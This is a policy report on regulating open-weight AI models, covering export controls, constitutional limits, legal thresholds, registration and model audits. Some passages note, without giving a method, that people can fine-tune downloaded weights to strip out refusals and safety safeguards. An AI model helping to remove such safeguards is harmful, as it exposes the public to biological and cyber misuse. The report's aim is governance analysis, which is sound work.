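Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A smaller run, such as the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, would still need about 1,700 chips for the same period. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer of that size, and few data centres could serve one.

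Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold them. Processing a request takes some more memory, but the total is still a few dozen chips rather than thousands. An order that small may not count as "significant" compute, and there are thousands of ordinary business orders like it.

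A user may not need to rent chips directly. Other companies can host a downloaded model and sell access to it by the token, as the suppliers in AISI's tests did. Some smaller models can run on a single consumer graphics chip.

Chip limits restrict how many copies of a model someone can run at once. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models on a threatening scale. That argument is reasonable for an attack on thousands of companies at once, but less reassuring for biology, where a few long conversations with one copy might give an attacker enough help.

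Controls on chips work best before a model exists. Once a developer has published the model's weights, the controls mostly affect how widely people can use it and how soon the developer can train a better one.

### Publication is the last point of control

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator has one company to deal with and can ask for tests, require changes or forbid the release. None of this is possible afterwards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states that developers lose control once they publish.

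A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them by deleting the original file, because other people will have copied it. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that this is often easy. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability, the developer can't correct it with an update as a software company could, since a malicious user has no reason to install one. A licence that forbids certain uses gives the developer grounds to sue, but this is little protection against someone who is anonymous or planning a serious crime.

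Under any rule on publication, the regulator therefore has to decide whether a model is dangerous before its weights are released. It may have only days to do so unless the law provides for a waiting period, and testing has to be routine by then.

### What American law allows

US export law generally does not control technology that is publicly available without restrictions on further sharing. This exemption covers model weights posted on a public website, such as the model library Hugging Face. The exemption makes sense for textbooks and scientific articles, which nobody could control anyway, but it also lets developers avoid export controls on a model by publishing its weights.

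The government tried to control weights directly in January 2025, when BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the control. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries facing limits would have reason to turn to open models as an "escape hatch". The rule never took full effect. BIS began to withdraw it on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Cheung and Wang wrote in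 August 2026 that no replacement had appeared and that Washington had no legal tool for controlling weights.

BIS could try to change how export controls treat published material. Encryption software is a precedent, since some of it remains controlled after publication unless the publisher meets certain conditions. In June 2026, Commerce placed a licence requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows how quickly it can act against a named company. But that case concerned access to closed models, so it did not settle whether the government can control weights that a developer publishes. A law from Congress would be a firmer basis for a general rule on publication.

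Such a law would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring people to get permission before they publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

The closest precedents for controls on publishing weights come from encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges found that requiring licences to publish encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The First Amendment claim for weights is weaker, because programmers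 write source code partly for other programmers to read and nobody can read a trillion weights. However, researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can study and build on their work.

Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whatever the courts decide. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, courts have expected licensing schemes for speech to provide quick decisions and prompt judicial review, and to put the burden of proof on the government. An agency under those conditions would need its staff and tests already in place, because it couldn't hold up a release for months while it hired people to test the model.

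### Releases from abroad

An American rule on publishing weights wouldn't bind a company in Beijing that uploads its own model. The United States could order American websites to remove the files, but other websites would still have them. It could also forbid American cloud companies to host the model or businesses to use it. These orders would mostly affect people who obey the law. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could put a ban on open-weight models into practice.

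Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models from particular countries or labelling them by origin. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. According to The Record, they found that start-ups and large companies were choosing these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and performed well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

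Those recommendations could protect an agency from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model or from depending on a supplier in a rival country, but they do almost nothing to prevent misuse. A hacker who wants to attack a hospital can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whichever model the hospital's own software uses.

Hedlin also wants the US government to support safer open-weight models so that the rest of the world doesn't rely on Chinese ones. Better American models might well win over ordinary businesses. But malicious users would still choose whichever model helped them most, so safer models would reduce misuse only if they drew away so many other users that developers stopped publishing the more dangerous ones.

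### The arguments for open release

The argument for restriction is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. If a regulator wrongly delays a harmless model, people lose some months of its use until the mistake is corrected, but the regulator can't undo the publication of a dangerous one. The Wire China makes the related point that tests may fail to measure a dangerous ability and so let through a model that anyone in the world can then adapt.

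Supporters of open release say that this comparison leaves out much of what people lose when weights are withheld. Researchers need the weights to examine how a model works internally, remove parts of it or repeat an experiment on exactly the same version. A company can change a closed model without warning, and then nobody can repeat the earlier work. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from industry, compares open weights with open-source software, which it says now supports most of the internet and much of the US military's computing. The comparison with software is fair on innovation but weaker on safety. Users of open-source software have an interest in installing fixes for its flaws, but the users who worry regulators would want to keep a model's ability to help make a pathogen.

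Open weights also offer privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records or clients' documents to another company. In this respect, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) is right that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. But keeping a user's data secure doesn't protect other people from that user, and running the model privately also removes anyone who might notice an attack being prepared.

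Competition is probably the strongest economic argument against banning the publication of weights. A ban would protect the big closed providers from some of their cheapest rivals, just as costly licences might. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that US businesses use through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which makes open models.

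Other governments worry more about independence. In June 2026, customers around the world lost access to two of Anthropic's models because of a US government order. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any company download and use it, and advertised access without borders. The city of Rio de Janeiro published an open model a day later. Lawfare describes both releases as responses to the American order. Both models must have been in preparation before the order, so it explains the advertising better than it explains the models themselves. Still, another government can't take away weights that someone already has.

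That independence has limits. Another article in Lawfare compares China's open models with the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to developing countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its network. A country that builds its services on a free model may still depend on the model's developer for the next version, and on related companies for chips and cloud services.

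People also disagree about which policy concentrates power more. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open models as a tool for activists under authoritarian governments, who can't trust a service that might report them or cut them off. Anthropic, which sells closed models, is more concerned that those governments will use powerful AI for military superiority and repression, and says the danger is the same whether or not they publish their models' weights. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army alone. If so, controls on chips might help, while a ban on publishing weights would only keep the model from people outside the army.

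A final objection is that restrictions may not work. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. Other companies soon had models about as capable as Mythos, which supports that doubt. But as Toner argues, making a capability harder to get for seven months still helps defenders who have a plan for that time.

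*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed. This fits most of these arguments better than either extreme. Research, privacy and competition depend on having good open models, but seldom on having one that can guide a novice through making a virus. A narrow limit on that ability would therefore do them relatively little harm. A limit on hacking ability would do much more harm, because defenders use the same skill to find flaws, and nearly every strong programming model has some of it.

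### China's decision

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government can do more about their publication than any other government. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and infers that it didn't see them as an unacceptable risk.

The Chinese government has several reasons to allow companies to publish model weights. Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many users while training new models, and publishing the weights lets others serve those users. Chinese chip makers can also adapt their products to a published model. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run it offline, without depending on a foreign supplier. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and a product manager at Z.ai told an interviewer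 that Western customers would not accept a Chinese company's closed service. Opinion within the industry is divided, however. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen 3 Max.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because China already watches its internet closely and running a top model takes expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to change it. President Xi Jinping supported open source in a July 2026 speech, but he also called for security and control.

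Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to combine the two. At a Supreme People's Court discussion in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the government, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. This is close to the limit that Hendrycks and colleagues propose on biology, but goes much further on computer systems. If officials applied that part strictly, it would probably have prevented the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

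On October 16, the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. A researcher quoted in the report says that "core" models are in the prohibited category and "important" ones in the restricted category. One stated purpose is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

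The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exclude technology that is already public. China would thus have much the same gap as the United States, since it can't recall what its companies have published. The exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the government was still accepting comments.

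In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by the Center for a New American Security, Chilukuri sees the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models and considers what it means for countries that want control over their own AI. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, argues that the draft is a reminder that Beijing can stop the flow of these models, but that it has no plan to do so now. If it did, the start-ups and research institutes that rely on Chinese models would lose the most.

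If Chinese releases stopped, planners in other countries would gain some time, but less than they might expect. On Raschka's figures for early December, the lag in general ability would have been about twelve weeks longer without Chinese releases, and only until American companies published something better.

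## Which developers the law covers, and how a regulator finds them

A regulator can order tests or delay a release only if the law gives it power over the developer and it knows the developer exists. Lawmakers usually define which developers the law covers by setting a threshold above which duties apply. The main European and American laws on highly capable models set thresholds that cover a few large companies. As these models spread, more of the people who hold or modify one will fall below those thresholds.

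### Four kinds of threshold

A training-compute threshold covers every model trained with more than a set number of operations. Developers can work out their model's total before training it, and nobody has to judge what the model can do. But a fixed threshold covers more models each year as training budgets grow, and better methods let developers build models with dangerous abilities while staying below it.

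A capability threshold covers every model with a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus. It matches the reason for regulating most closely, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a developer whose duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

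A company-size threshold is based on revenue or spending. A regulator can check it against the company's accounts, and it spares small firms the paperwork, but it exempts them regardless of what their models can do.

A frontier-relative threshold covers models within a set distance of the largest or most capable one at the time. For example, it might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. The number of covered models stays fairly steady, but the rule stops applying to older models that are no less dangerous than before. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a model that was the largest at release would fall below the one-tenth threshold after about 17 months.

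### What the four laws cover

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a model belongs to this class if evaluations show that it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the test is relative to the frontier. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. Caputo expects this compute threshold to matter most in practice because it is the only clear cut-off.

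The three American laws share most of their wording. They are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. In each, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

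Every frontier developer has to publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so a company with $300 million in revenue could train a frontier model and hide a critical incident without facing those fines in any of the three states.

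Legislators narrowed the laws as they revised them. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists changes that raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause. It also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

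The distillation clause would have covered fewer followers than it appears to, because the duties in that version applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million copying a stronger model would still have been exempt.

The California Legislature knew that its law had this kind of gap. It wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also found that their models might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

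### Four invented developers

Consider four developers:

- a leading American laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue
- a start-up with $40 million in revenue that fine-tunes an open-weight model until it matches last year's frontier
- a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights
- an anonymous group that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model

Suppose the start-up and the group both begin with a model that took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The foreign laboratory appears twice in the table because its position depends on how much compute it used.

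| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Covered | Covered in full | Covered in full | Covered in full |
| Start-up | Only after very heavy fine-tuning, or by a Commission decision | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign laboratory, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Only by a Commission decision | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign laboratory, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Light duties; full duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is deployed or runs in the state | Light duties; full duties above $500 million in revenue |
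| Anonymous group | Not covered in practice | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All of these laws cover Anthropic, the leading laboratory, but they may not cover some of its models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If that figure includes every stage of training, they are not frontier models under the state laws, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the report those laws require for each new frontier model. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so its law probably still covers many of them.

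The state laws don't cover the start-up because another developer did most of the training. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model. Illinois's definition is looser, which leaves some room to argue that a company that fine-tunes a model must count the compute used to train the original. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. That leaves some doubt about whether the law covers a company that extensively retrains another developer's model.

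The argument makes no difference in this case. The start-up would have to add about 16 times the compute of the original training run to bring its model up to 10^26 FLOP, and even then it would have only the light duties. At $2 an hour for a chip that achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the added compute would cost around $130 million, more than three times the start-up's revenue.

The European threshold is easier to reach. The start-up could bring the total to 10^25 FLOP for about $6 million at the same prices, though fine-tuning usually takes far less compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The capability test may not cover the model either, because a model that matches last year's frontier doesn't match this year's most advanced models.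 The Commission could still designate the model if it found out about it.

The foreign laboratory deploys its model under the state laws when it publishes the weights, because others can then use and copy the model. New York's law applies to models that operate even partly in the state, which could include a downloaded copy running there. If the laboratory used more than 10^26 FLOP, enforcing the laws is harder than establishing that they apply. A company that sells to American customers has a reason to comply, but one with no staff, property or customers in the United States may ignore a $1 million fine. If the laboratory used only as much compute as Kimi K2.5 did, it has no duties under these laws.

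The anonymous group escapes the law because removing safeguards takes very little compute, and a regulator wouldn't know whom to fine anyway. Its lack of a company doesn't exempt it, since New York and Illinois both define a "person" to include a group acting in concert. Ordinary criminal law still applies if the group uses the model to attack someone, but prosecution usually comes after the harm.

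### How many models will cross the thresholds

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will probably grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast it in three steps:

1. They projected the total computing used for AI. One estimate had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while the growth of past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for a median of about 4.1.
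2. They assumed that 40% of this computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, the models in each tenfold size range receive 8 to 13 times as much compute in total as those in the range below.

Kumar and Manning repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of results count all models released by the end of the year, and the last counts only that year's new models.

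| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A regulator using the European figure would thus oversee more than three times as many models at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025. With a threshold tied to the largest run, it would deal with about 15 new models each year, but it would need to know the size of that run, which companies often keep secret.

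When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual model counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This test is limited because they built the model with data from the same years. Their estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence because they fitted the trends without that year's data. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had recorded 24. However, they had set the size of the year's largest training run to match the real one.

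Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects faster growth, with about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and about 80 by 2028, compared with their 47. It projects over 200 by 2030, though its scenarios range from 61 if investment levels off to 528 if investment booms.

Both studies draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement on rapid growth is not independent confirmation. The database also leaves out many less prominent models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but only 156 met its test of notability. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 was made by training V3 further. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

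Kumar and Manning's latest actual counts are from April 2025, when about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Leading companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to make a firm count for 2026. The forecasts for 10^26 may be too high, because McCandlish's disclosure shows that one leading company has improved its models without crossing that threshold each time.

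The forecasts also count models, but a regulator needs to know how many companies it will be dealing with. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest run uses half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train on that scale. If it uses 5%, there could be 20. They treat anything in this range as possible, so their results do little to narrow down the number of developers. They also leave out companies that modify other developers' models, and those companies may become the largest group.

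### Why training compute is a weaker signal than it was

When legislators first chose compute thresholds, around 99% of the compute for a leading model went into pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. Regulators could therefore use large pretraining runs to identify which developers to watch and to estimate how capable their next models would be.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers, and needs much less compute than pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

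Reasoning models also perform better when they use more computing power for each answer. In the hacking study by Lyptus, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle much longer tasks when it had more tokens. Its training compute hadn't changed, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't reflect the difference. Someone could also run dozens of small models together, each below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that this is safer than running one large model.

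Training compute is getting harder to define, too. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a law would have to answer:

- Does the total include the compute another model used to write the training data?
- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all that use count as training?
- If a model above the threshold designs a much more efficient one below it, does the new model inherit its status?

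States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Companies could also arrange their accounting to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to investigate the details of training, which would take up expert staff's time without making anything safer.

The largest training runs have kept growing so far, although Caputo suggested in early 2025 that growth in pretraining might be ending because developers were running out of good data. Regulators can therefore still use very large runs to identify the companies with the most resources, but a small run is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

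Caputo's more important warning may be about how officials work in practice. The European Commission can manage with a loose definition while the few leading companies are well known, because it can examine each new model from OpenAI or another leader. If many developers reach the same level by different methods, the Commission will no longer be able to rely on a general sense of which developers matter.

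### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would rather have the law target large developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American developers are at the frontier.

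Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the choice with how governments regulate medicines and banking. Governments approve the drug itself because it rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank rather than its products because those products can turn risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI service resembles a bank, since attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing it.

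Rules for the whole company can also address dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop a rival state from stealing a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Two of its models could also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone, for example if one can act skilfully on its own but lacks knowledge of dangerous biology, and a weaker one has that knowledge.

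Company-wide rules also avoid disputes about when a changed model counts as a new one. A company could report at regular intervals, rather than at each release, on any major new ability it has found in the systems it trains or uses.

A threshold based on research spending would cover well-funded developers that fall below the revenue threshold in the state laws. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue, so it would have only the light duties in California, however powerful its model. A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, as the state laws do when they count affiliates' revenue.

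The main objection is that a $1 billion threshold misses small followers. The invented start-up and the anonymous group spend far less, and a foreign laboratory might too. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that rules for large companies might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They would still want such rules, because the most advanced developers would continue to create their own risks.

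For everyone else, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". If only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier could build the dangerous systems, a second set of rules for those firms might work, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

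Their reply justifies special rules for the leading companies, but those rules aren't enough on their own. Open-weight models catch up within months, so a law that covers only the leaders would soon miss many of the people who have a given capability, even if it worked perfectly on the companies it covered.

### How a regulator learns that a developer exists

A regulator can learn about developers from the companies themselves, from reports of something going wrong, or from employees. The four laws combine these sources differently:

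| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Notice to the Commission for each model | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | No fixed number of days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Through a general EU directive | In the law itself | None in the law itself | In the law itself |

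**Registration.** In New York, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a new statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people the state can contact. Illinois requires much the same information, and both states publish a list of the companies that have filed.

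A public list lets competitors and journalists notice which companies are missing. But it contains only companies that have crossed both the compute and revenue thresholds and reported it. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

Europe's notice requirement is better suited to finding new developers because it doesn't depend on revenue. A provider has to tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of learning that its model will meet it, which can be before training ends. The Commission could learn of a well-funded newcomer before that company had any customers.

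**Incident reports.** All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a hospital or a security researcher could alert officials to an unregistered developer. Officials must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

The definition of an incident leaves out some of the most useful warnings. Under all three laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered such a theft would usually have no duty under that clause to tell the state until someone got hurt. The New York State Senate's 2025 version had required large developers to report theft within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Dropping that wording was a loss for regulators trying to track the spread of a capability, because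 a theft gives the model to someone who will never register.

**Whistleblowers.** An employee may be the only person who can tell the government that a company has secretly crossed a threshold. California bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and provide monthly updates on their response. Illinois has similar rules.

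These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster might know best how much compute a model used, but may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Staff at the invented start-up would have to rely on it too, because their employer isn't a frontier developer.

None of these duties would reveal the anonymous group, which won't register or report itself and has no employees to protect. A regulator would more likely hear about it from a website that hosts its files or a cloud company that checks its customers, but the three state laws don't require either to report the group.

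## Testing, auditing and approving a growing number of models

Once a regulator has found a developer, it can test the developer's models, check whether the company follows its own safety rules, or require it to get permission before training or releasing a model. A regulator can do this individually for a handful of companies, but if there were fifty, it would have to decide which models to examine closely and whom to trust with the rest.

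### Evaluation, audit and approval

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves. It might test whether the model can break into a simulated company network, or whether it refuses to help someone make a virus. An audit checks whether a developer did what it said it would do, such as running every test in its published safety plan or limiting which employees can copy the weights. Approval is a regulator's permission to train or release a model, and requiring it has little effect unless the regulator can refuse.

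Evaluation and audit are easy to confuse, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for both. The distinction matters because a company could fully follow its safety plan and still build a dangerous model if the plan was weak. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, would have an outside body audit each large developer every year. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this audit would test compliance with the company's own plan but wouldn't show whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

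| | Question | Legal power needed | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | Access to closed models before release, with their safeguards off; none for published weights | Hacking, biology and machine learning; secure computers |
| Audit | Did the developer keep its commitments and obey the law? | Access to records and staff; penalties for false statements | Auditing, computer security and knowledge of how AI companies work |
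| Approval | May the developer train or release this model? | A law against going ahead without permission, with a route of appeal | Setting a standard for acceptable risk and defending decisions in court |

Approval is the hardest to keep up to date. Khan points out that when a US agency changes binding requirements, it normally has to invite public comments and give reasons for each change. That protects companies from arbitrary rules, but it also means a standard written for this year's models may still apply to next year's.

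### Who does this work in 2026

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States mainly evaluate models. They test closed models before release by agreement with the developers, and they can download open-weight models like anyone else. Both test how well models can hack, and CAISI also measures general ability and how readily models refuse dangerous requests. Neither can forbid a release. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it clear legal powers and access to classified computers for testing. The European Commission already has stronger powers. The AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, if a serious risk remains, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

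Some outside evaluators now work inside companies. Amodei called in the autumn for companies to give evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic has since begun working with some. An evaluator with this access could study a model long before its release, see how staff use it and notice which tests the company skipped. But Anthropic does this by choice, and companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily.

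From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent private audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Companies below the law's revenue threshold are exempt.

Massachusetts may require evaluations sooner. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state Senate has passed a provision that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill lacks this provision, and the two chambers have been negotiating since July 30. The bill dies if they don't agree by January 5, 2027.

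### The White House Accord

The leading American companies have also promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

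- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including hacking and biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The external check is closer to an audit than an evaluation, because it concerns the company's controls rather than the model's abilities.

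The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also be hired before there are any standards to audit against. If each company writes its own standards, all six auditors could reach favourable conclusions that can't be compared with one another.

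The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. For now, the accord doesn't bind developers that didn't sign it, including Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, and every Chinese developer.

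### From five developers to fifty

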